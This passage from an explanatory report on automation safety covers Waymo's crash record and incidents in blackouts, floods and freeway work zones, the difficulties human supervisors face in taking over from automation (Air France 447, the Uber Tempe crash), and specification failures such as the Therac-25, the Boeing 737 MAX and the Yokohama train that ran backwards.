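The human drivers whom Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in two by June 2026, assuming there were no others. If they were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of two or fewer, so the result is encouraging but just misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. The comparison is also rough, because the human rate is an average over whole urban areas. Waymo has almost reached RAND's figure of 275 million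 miles, but that distance would be sufficient evidence only if nobody had died.

The 95 per cent reduction is for crashes with serious injury or death, and should not be applied to deaths alone. If Waymo's three crashes of that kind include these two fatal ones, it had only about two thirds fewer fatal crashes. With such small numbers, the difference between the two reductions may be luck. It could also be real, since careful driving does little to protect a stationary taxi from a speeding car.

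### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also reports that a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to the congestion.

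During San Francisco's power outages, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's co-chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. He sent five messages in three hours, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). Waymo suspended its service at 6 p.m., and the executive later told him that the cars had cleared from the places he named before 7 p.m. The messages do not show how long the fire engine waited or whether anyone was harmed.

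A driverless taxi that stops in a junction may be safe for its passenger but, unlike a stopped train, may endanger someone else by blocking an ambulance. The crash rate includes such a stop only if another vehicle hits the taxi.

A backlog can build up quickly. In an invented example, the remote staff can clear 80 requests a minute, but 120 arrive. The queue grows by 40 a minute, so after half an hour 1,200 requests are waiting. If the staff answer them in order, the last one waits 1,200 ÷ 80 = 15 minutes.

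If 90 requests a minute arrived instead, the wait after half an hour would be less than four minutes. A rise of a third, from 90 to 120 requests a minute, therefore makes the wait four times as long. At 40 requests a minute, the staff would answer almost at once, so response times on ordinary days would not show how long the waits could become in a surge. Even if requests fell from 120 back to 40 a minute after the first half-hour, the staff would need another half-hour to clear the queue.

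The example optimistically assumes that waiting cars do not create new requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. He also suspects that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, though he presents this as speculation and not as an account of what happened at Waymo.

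Waymo's remedy is to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. In the example, cutting confirmation requests by a third would stop the queue from growing. But the company introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and removing them gives people fewer chances to catch errors. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, said the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said regulators should demand proof that the cars could cope with an earthquake.

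Koopman's concern seems justified, because in an earthquake many cars might need help at once for the same reason (a common-cause failure), and the remote staff might lose contact with them. Something similar happened on a small scale on 4 July 2026, when dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio. Many people nearby lost mobile phone service, and some of the cars ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026).

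### School buses, floods and roadworks

In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because some had passed school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop arms out (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Passing a stopped school bus endangers children, but it doesn't add to the crash rate unless the car hits someone. The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) reports further incidents after the recall. It also describes a Waymo that blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, and notes that federal crash data rarely include such delays.

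In April 2026, a flood in San Antonio swept an empty Waymo into a creek. Waymo recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles and in May suspended its service in six southern cities, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). On 18 November, at least five Waymos stopped on flooded streets in San Francisco. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) reports that one passenger waited about half an hour before staff moved the car remotely. The following week, Waymo suspended its service there before the next storm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Suspending service is a sensible precaution when the forecast gives enough warning, but a power cut or an earthquake may happen without any.

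Regulators have acted most firmly on freeways. Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026, after its cars had driven into closed work zones more than a dozen times, and filed a recall report in June (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It later resumed the rides, but on 5 November three Waymos entered another closed work zone, and the next day one tried to pass police cars that were slowing the traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said that the work-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. It also stopped freeway rides in other states.

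The company's low crash rate covers only surface streets, so it does not address the DMV's concerns. Even a freeway crash rate might have looked good in early November, because the cars had entered the work zones without hitting anyone.

New California rules also deal with obstruction. Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, and local officials can order driverless cars to leave an emergency zone and stay out, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports a two-minute limit for clearing the zone. That limit will be difficult to meet if the cars are waiting in a 15-minute queue for help.

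### Could these harms cancel the gain?

Waymo estimates that its taxis had 55 fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles. If, hypothetically, one in every 100 incidents of a taxi blocking an emergency vehicle caused a death or serious injury, it would take 5,500 such incidents to offset that reduction. If the rate were one in ten, it would take 550. News reports describe only a handful of incidents. Many more may go unreported, but cities would probably have noticed 550.

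A rare disaster could do more damage. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) estimates that the company now prevents one crash with serious or fatal injuries every eight days, or about 45 a year. To cancel that benefit, stalled taxis would have to cause about 2,250 additional deaths and serious injuries in an earthquake that strikes once in 50 years. This seems very unlikely with a fleet of a few thousand cars, but a much larger fleet could block many more streets.

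Extra traffic probably would not cancel the gain either. Waymo says its cars would have to increase total driving by more than 80 per cent before they caused a net increase in crashes, but this understates its case. If a Waymo mile has 18 per cent of the injury crashes of a human mile, the taxis would have to drive more than five times as far as the cars they replace before injury crashes rose.

The uncounted harms therefore seem unlikely to outweigh the reduction in serious injuries. For deaths alone, the margin is much smaller. Waymo has been in about four fewer fatal crashes than would be expected at the human rate, so four deaths from late ambulances or fire engines would roughly cancel the difference. The difference may also be partly luck.

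Better data could settle much of this. Fire and ambulance services could log every delay that a stopped vehicle causes, how long it lasted, and whether a person was driving. The comparison is needed because human drivers block emergency vehicles too. Cameras on school buses could show how often human-driven and driverless cars pass illegally. Companies could publish how long their cars stand in traffic lanes and how long requests for help wait in the busiest hour of the year, since an annual average would obscure the long waits during a blackout. They could also list crashes that happened near their cars without any contact with them. Teoh and colleagues want every company to report its mileage by month and location. California will require companies to report incidents to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 for serious ones. Those reports could provide some of these counts if they include delays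 as well as collisions.

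## People who supervise automation and must take over

Waymo took the driver out of its taxis, but airlines, power plants and most car makers still rely on a person to supervise the automation and take over when it fails. On the invented railway, the software missed ten faults a year and had one more accident than the drivers. A supervisor who caught two of those faults would make the railway safer than it was with drivers.

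A supervisor can therefore be useful without being very good. However, supervising tends to make people worse at taking over.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why supervising automation and taking over from it is hard, drawing mainly on industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge describes a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that usually includes emergencies.

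Operators need practice at those tasks, but they lose it when the automation does the work. When experienced operators change a plant's temperature, for example, they make a few well-timed adjustments and the temperature moves smoothly to the new value. Beginners overshoot and have to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching the automation may overshoot too. It is then hard to tell whether the original fault or the operator's corrections are making the readings swing.

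Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire them. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the plant, but a supervisor may have to take over at once.

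Supervisors have to keep watching while the automation runs. Studies of vigilance showed that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Having operators log the readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, using more information, the supervisor can't check each one as it happens.

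Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. She bases her argument on other researchers' studies and does not estimate how often takeovers fail.

### Complacency, automation bias and mode confusion

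Complacency means checking automation too little because it usually works. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues asked people to do several tasks in a simple flight simulator while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. People caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when its reliability kept changing.

Looking away can be a reasonable response to automation that hardly ever fails, especially for someone with other work to do. Highly automated cars make it easier for drivers to turn to other tasks, and a 2014 review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, found that drivers who did so became less aware of their situation. The evidence on partially automated cars is less clear. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and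 Engagement*, describe earlier findings as mixed.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a computer's advice instead of checking the evidence. People may miss a problem because the computer didn't flag it, or follow a recommendation that is wrong. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases, with diagnostic suggestions from a language model. Half the doctors received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others, even though all 44 had taken a course on using AI. The trial was small and involved no real patients, so the size of the effect in a hospital could be quite different.

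Mode confusion happens when a person thinks a machine is in one mode and it is in another. In January 1992, an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg hit a mountain, and 87 people died. The crew used the same dial to set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the autopilot's mode. A likely explanation for the crash is that they meant to descend at 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in rate mode and treated the same digits as 3,300 feet a minute. At a typical approach speed of 150 knots, an angle of 3.3 degrees means descending at about 900 feet a minute.

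### Does more automation make failures worse?

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same task. They counted a system as more automated if the computer did more of the work at a given stage or also took on later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the versions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1.

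| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally improved performance while it worked and made performance worse when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. According to a NASA presentation, the harm is greatest the first time the automation fails.

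The effect seemed strongest when the computer went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. But only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and some of the researchers behind the meta-analysis had run those two experiments. That is too little evidence for a general design rule. The correlations also show how consistently performance changed, not by how much, so a railway could not use them to predict accidents.

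The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, instead studied licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. The crews carried out procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their awareness rose with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear. These results fitted the doubts Jamieson and Skraaning already had. They had argued in their reply to Kaber that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not only in degree.

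Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defended their meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Their main objection was that the automation in the simulator never failed. A valve in the plant failed to close while the computerised procedures kept working, and better support might well help a crew deal with a faulty valve. They also objected that the study measured awareness by asking which readings were important, not what the readings were. They argued that it had no measure of routine performance, that with eight crews in each condition it might have missed a real difference, and that the operators' own ratings fit the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning responded to each criticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their conclusions.

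The objection about the valve seems right, and it means the simulator study did not properly test the lumberjack effect. But the study's critics have little evidence of their own from real control rooms. In experiments with emergency procedures for nuclear plants, Tao found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload but lowered awareness. The awareness result contradicts Jamieson and Skraaning's.

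The kinds of failure researchers test may also matter. Many experiments make the automation fail at random, whereas experienced operators can often learn when to expect trouble. In 2024, Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only two that tested failures of the wider system, such as automation working as designed in conditions its designers had not planned for. Designers should probably expect trained crews to do worse after a failure if the automation normally does more of the work, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much worse.

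### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, used the flight recorders to reconstruct what followed. When the speed readings diverged, the autopilot and the automatic thrust control disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode that no longer protected the aircraft from a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

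One copilot took control and raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, which made the aircraft climb and lose speed. His colleague noticed and told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds.

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, starting 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Neither copilot mentioned it. The pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall.

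Mode confusion may have contributed. The flight director, whose bars show the pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and then came back. Before the failure it had been guiding the aircraft to fly level, but now it was set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. The crew never called out the change. The BEA thinks the pilot may have followed the bars, believing they would keep him at cruising altitude. The procedure for unreliable airspeed recommends switching the flight director off.

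By the time the captain returned, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, with the wings meeting the air at more than 40 degrees. The measured speeds had become so low that the computers treated them as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the correct action, the speeds became valid and the warning started again. The recording ended four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

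The automation stopped flying the aircraft with little warning, gave misleading guidance and silenced the stall warning during a stall. The pilot's inputs caused the stall, though, and none of the three men recognised it. The wider aviation system relied on crews recognising a stall warning within seconds, even though most pilots hear one only a few times in their careers after initial training. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The one at the controls had flown 61 hours in the previous 30 days, but had made only one landing and two take-offs. Since the autopilot does most of the flying in cruise, those hours had probably given him little practice at flying by hand.

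Other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise and landed safely. The accident shows how a takeover can fail, but not how often.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a supervisor in the driver's seat. According to the NTSB, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, so it left the response to the supervisor.

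She was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A rough calculation supports this. At 45 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second (both assumed figures) stops in about 59 metres. Without braking, the car would cover that distance in about three seconds.

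Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Fortune (2019) reports that Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one less than five months before the crash, and that the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan. Uber rarely used recordings from the camera inside the car to check whether supervisors were paying attention.

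The design depended on the software and the supervisor not failing at the same time. But a supervisor is more likely to look away when the software has worked for a long period without help, so their failures are not independent. This car had driven itself for 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a fixed route.

### Measuring the loss of skill

Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. The pilots could still fly mostly well by hand, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these tasks.

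Hand-flying can also suffer from lack of practice. In 2016, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hörmann asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand in a simulator, and found that those with less practice flew it less precisely. But they did not follow the same pilots over time, so they could not measure how quickly each pilot's skill declined.

AI may have similar effects. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues looked at 19 experienced doctors in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one growth that could become cancerous in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, in examinations done without the AI, they did so in 22.4 per cent. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes, such as a heavier workload, could explain some of the fall.

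People may also fail to learn the skills they need to supervise AI. In a randomised experiment published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar set of software tools. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check an AI's code. Bainbridge had a similar concern about later generations of operators, although a short experiment can't show what happens over a career.

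### Why the risk is hard to measure

The software on the invented railway misses ten faults a year. If 500 people supervise its trains, each will face one about once in 50 years. The railway would need to observe roughly 100 of these faults to estimate, within ten percentage points, the share that supervisors catch. That would take ten years, during which the software and the staff would both change.

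Drills provide more data, but people usually know they are coming. In 2013, Casner and colleagues gave 18 airline pilots emergencies such as stalls and engine failures in a simulator. The pilots responded well when the emergencies came up as they did in training, but much less consistently when they came as a surprise. A good score in a scheduled drill is therefore weak evidence that someone will handle a real takeover well.

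When a takeover fails, investigators may record the accident as human error. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, described this in 2019 as a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, an operator who may have had little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She uses Three Mile Island and Air France 447 as examples.

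The Tempe crash partly fits her argument. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, while the supervisor pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The NTSB named the supervisor's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause, but it also listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and lack of measures against complacency as contributing causes. The supervisor was at fault for watching her phone, but Uber had created a job in which people were likely to stop paying attention.

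If investigators record such a crash only as "driver distraction", it adds to the case for automating more driving, even though the driver was distracted while supervising automation.

### What can help

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them time in a simulator. Casner's results suggest that operators should practise diagnosing faults as well as handling the controls. Trainers can't simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted them to teach general strategies too. Surprise drills would test these strategies better than scheduled drills.

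Better displays could also make takeovers easier. Automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automation to report unusual changes and to fail in an obvious way. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, argue that nuclear operators must be able to understand and predict what automation does. But there is little evidence that better displays improve takeovers. Onnasch and colleagues found no such effect in their 18 experiments, though they had too little data to rule it out.

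Another option is to leave people with part of the task. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) compared a computer that did everything with one that found and identified targets but left the decision to fire to a person. People responded faster in a monitoring task when they kept the final decision. The division of work can also change over time. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people who temporarily took back a task from the automation were better at noticing its failures afterwards.

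The drawback of such adaptive sharing is that people need time to switch from monitoring to control and must always know which tasks are theirs. Even two people can fail to make clear who is in control, as on Air France 447, where each copilot at one point took control from the other without saying so.

Companies can also check that supervisors are paying attention. After the Tempe crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars, monitored their attention in real time and left the Volvo's emergency braking on. Leaving the braking on is probably the most valuable of these changes, because it works even if both people are looking away. Uber told investigators that its newer software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before impact.

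If a system has a safe state, designers may be able to avoid relying on a human takeover. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response to failures that develop within seconds. If engineers can't provide that response and failure would be unacceptable, she thought they should not build the system. Driverless metros and Waymo's taxis can usually stop, although the taxis may then have to queue for remote help. An airliner at cruising height has to keep flying, so anyone planning to operate one with a single pilot has to explain who will take over if that pilot can't fly.

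## Errors of specification and design

A train without a driver or attendant depends on what its designers anticipated. They record this in a specification, a written statement of what the controller must do in each situation. Software can follow its specification exactly and still cause an accident if the specification leaves out a situation that an operator would have noticed.

*Chapter 33. Control*, from the process-safety book *What Went Wrong?*, gives a simple example. A site had an alarm that sounded if the pressure in its firefighting water supply fell, so that staff could bring in another supply. Someone shut off the water by mistake, but the alarm stayed silent because water trapped in the pipe kept the pressure up. That water would soon have run out if anyone had opened a hydrant. The alarm could detect low pressure, as its specification required, but the designers had wanted it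 to detect that no water was available.

Tests rarely expose such an error, because testers usually check a system against its specification. Even if this alarm passed many tests, they would show only that it detected low pressure.

Some omissions are deliberate. As the BAE Systems engineers pointed out, designers often leave awkward conditions to the operator. If a later design removes the operator but keeps the old specification, nothing handles those conditions.

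### How often the specification is at fault

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, studied 34 incidents involving control systems to find out at which stage of development things had gone wrong. The current edition of the study is *Out of control* (2003). According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary causes fell into five groups. The incident counts below are calculated from the percentages.

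| Where the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after the system entered service | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The 44 per cent figure, which engineers often quote, does not come from a random sample of incidents. HSE wanted to raise awareness of technical causes, and used cases in which simple precautions would have prevented an obvious defect. Incidents with obscure causes were therefore less likely to be included. HSE has not updated the analysis since the first edition in 1995, so it covers no software written after that.

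Even a random sample of 34 would be too small to give a precise figure. If 15 of the 34 incidents began with the specification, the true share could plausibly be from 29 to 61 per cent. HSE advises against generalising from so few cases.

The study also can't give a failure rate, because it doesn't count the control systems that worked or the hours they ran. If better maintenance had prevented all five incidents in that row, the share attributed to specification would have risen to 52 per cent, even though the specifications were no worse.

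Hindsight also affects the classification, because after an accident an analyst can nearly always write a requirement that would have prevented it, then blame the specification for omitting it. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, agree with HSE that requirements are the main problem. They attribute most computer-related accidents to omissions and mishandled conditions in the requirements, but they don't give a count. Specification errors seem to be common, but any figure for how common would be unreliable.

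### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine from Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed 11 of them. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died.

The Therac-25 treated tumours near the skin with a weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the area. For deeper tumours, it used a far stronger beam and placed a metal target in its path to turn the electrons into X-rays. The strong beam was extremely dangerous without the target. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had physical devices, called hardware interlocks, that shut off the beam if parts were in the wrong positions. AECL did not include all of these in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

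In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, entered an X-ray treatment by mistake and quickly changed it to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made during that time. The machine fired a beam of X-ray strength with no target in place. The screen showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the prescription, so the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. The patient died five months later.

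Feitelson, a computer scientist, attributes the overdoses to race conditions, in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. The error at Tyler appeared only when someone typed quickly. Operators type that way after months of practice, but testers may never do so.

AECL had assumed that software with a good record would remain safe with fewer interlocks. But the Therac-20's software contained the same error, and the machine's interlocks had kept it from hurting anyone. At a training centre in Chicago, students who edited treatments in unusual ways kept blowing the Therac-20's fuses, and nobody understood why until after the Tyler accidents. No accident record included these incidents, because the hardware had prevented any injury.

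AECL also had earlier warnings. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, it suspected a faulty switch but couldn't reproduce the fault. It modified the machines and claimed to have made them safer by at least five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner report that the machine in Yakima, Washington, received the modification in September and overdosed a patient in December. The physicist and the operator at Tyler eventually found the timing error themselves, by retyping the treatment at speed until the message came back.

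The company's 1983 safety analysis gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy, and 4 × 10⁻⁹ that it would select the wrong mode. But Leveson and Turner report that the analysts had left out any programming errors that remained after testing, so the figures covered only hardware faults.

The Therac-25 is not purely a case of bad specification, because its software also contained coding errors, which Leveson and Turner consider fairly unusual in such accidents. The design mistake was to let software set up the beam without enough independent protection against setup errors. How AECL came to accept this design is not fully known because, as Leveson notes in *Medical Devices*, there was never an official investigation and information about the software's development is incomplete. Engineers have not entirely abandoned the practice. Leveson observes in her 30-year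 retrospective, *The Therac-25*, that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX's engines are larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s. When the wings meet the air at a steep angle, the engine housings produce lift, which makes the nose easier to raise than the regulations allow. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

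MCAS originally acted only if the aircraft was at a steep angle to the air and a separate sensor showed that it was in a sharp manoeuvre. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It dropped the manoeuvre condition, which was not useful at those speeds, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors on each flight, so without the manoeuvre condition, a single faulty reading could activate it.

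On 29 October 2018, the sensor that MCAS was using on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times, but the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a faulty reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew switched off the electric trim, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. When they switched the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

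The software did what Boeing had specified. Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted activation like any other runaway trim and correct it within seconds, even though its manuals for pilots did not mention MCAS. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, but the NTSB found in 2019 that it had not simulated the sensor failure itself, which also sets off a stall warning and makes the speed and height readings disagree. The pilots in the crashes therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, rather than the single one Boeing had tested.

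Some people at Boeing had seen signs of the danger. In 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and Boeing noted that such a delay could be catastrophic. In December 2015, an engineer emailed colleagues to ask whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

The Lion Air crew on the aircraft's previous flight had dealt with the same fault by switching off the electric trim. They landed safely but did not mention the switches in the technical log, so the next crew did not know what had saved the aircraft the night before.

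The reliability target for MCAS depended on Boeing's prediction of how pilots would react. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", which permits about one per 100,000 flight hours. The limit for a "catastrophic" failure is one per billion flight hours, and the rules do not allow a single fault to cause one. A design that relied on one sensor could not have met that standard.

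After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the unmodified aircraft would have about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash happened about three months after the estimate. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the controls.

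### The Yokohama train that ran backwards

On 1 June 2019, a driverless train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line left the terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffers at about 25 km/h. The crash injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021).

Two wires carried the signals that set the motors' direction. *Accident investigation of an automated guideway transit running in reverse* (Ishida and Yamamoto, 2022) lists the four possible combinations of those signals.

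| Outbound wire | Inbound wire | Direction of the motors |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Dead | Outbound |
| Dead | Live | Inbound |
| Live | Live | None (the train stops) |
| Dead | Dead | Same as before |

The train's outbound wire had probably been rubbing against a steel edge since the train left the factory in 2013. The wire broke less than an hour before the accident, during an outbound trip. With both direction wires now dead, the motors kept running in the last direction they had stored, which was outbound, so nobody noticed the fault. On the return trip the inbound wire came on as normal, and the train reached the terminus. When the ground equipment signalled it to go outbound again, both wires were dead and the last stored direction was inbound, so the motors drove the train towards the buffers.

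The equipment on the ground checked the direction before departure, but it read a different pair of wires, which showed "outbound". The train also had a detector for running backwards. It compared the movement of the wheels with the live direction wire, so it did nothing when neither wire was live. Its designers planned for a train rolling back slowly as it started on a slope, not one driving backwards under power.

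The specification required the motors to retain the last direction when both wires were dead. It did not specify how they should respond to an order to accelerate in that state. The manufacturer of the motor controls assumed that another circuit would block such an order, as it does on ordinary trains. The train's manufacturer thought the memory mattered only during braking. The line's older trains had no such memory and would not have moved in the same situation.

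Each part had worked well on other trains, and the danger came from combining them. Leveson and Turner had already concluded from the Therac-25 that safety is a property of the whole system, so a component's good record in one system does not guarantee that it will be safe in another.

On a staffed train, the railway would expect the crew to notice and stop. Assuming steady acceleration, the train took about seven seconds to cover the 24.5 metres to the buffers. If its brakes slowed it as quickly as it had accelerated, a driver would have had to apply them within the first five seconds to stop in time. An alert driver could probably have done so.

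People could also have seen the problem years earlier. The railway and the train's manufacturer held 32 design review meetings, and 31 more with the equipment suppliers. The participants discussed broken wires in some control circuits, but not in this one. The investigators asked about six other operators of driverless lines, and all six already compared several direction signals and would not move a train if the signals disagreed. The suppliers had also kept some details of their equipment secret, which made the memory function harder for others to question.

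The investigators describe companies that judged safety from review meetings and the past performance of parts, not from a calculated failure rate. An accurate failure rate for the wire wouldn't have helped much, because an analyst who knew only ordinary trains would have expected a broken direction wire to stop the train and would have counted the fault as safe. The railway has since changed the software so that the motors run only when exactly one of the two direction wires is live, and the emergency brake comes on if the train moves when both are dead.

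### A method for finding unsafe commands

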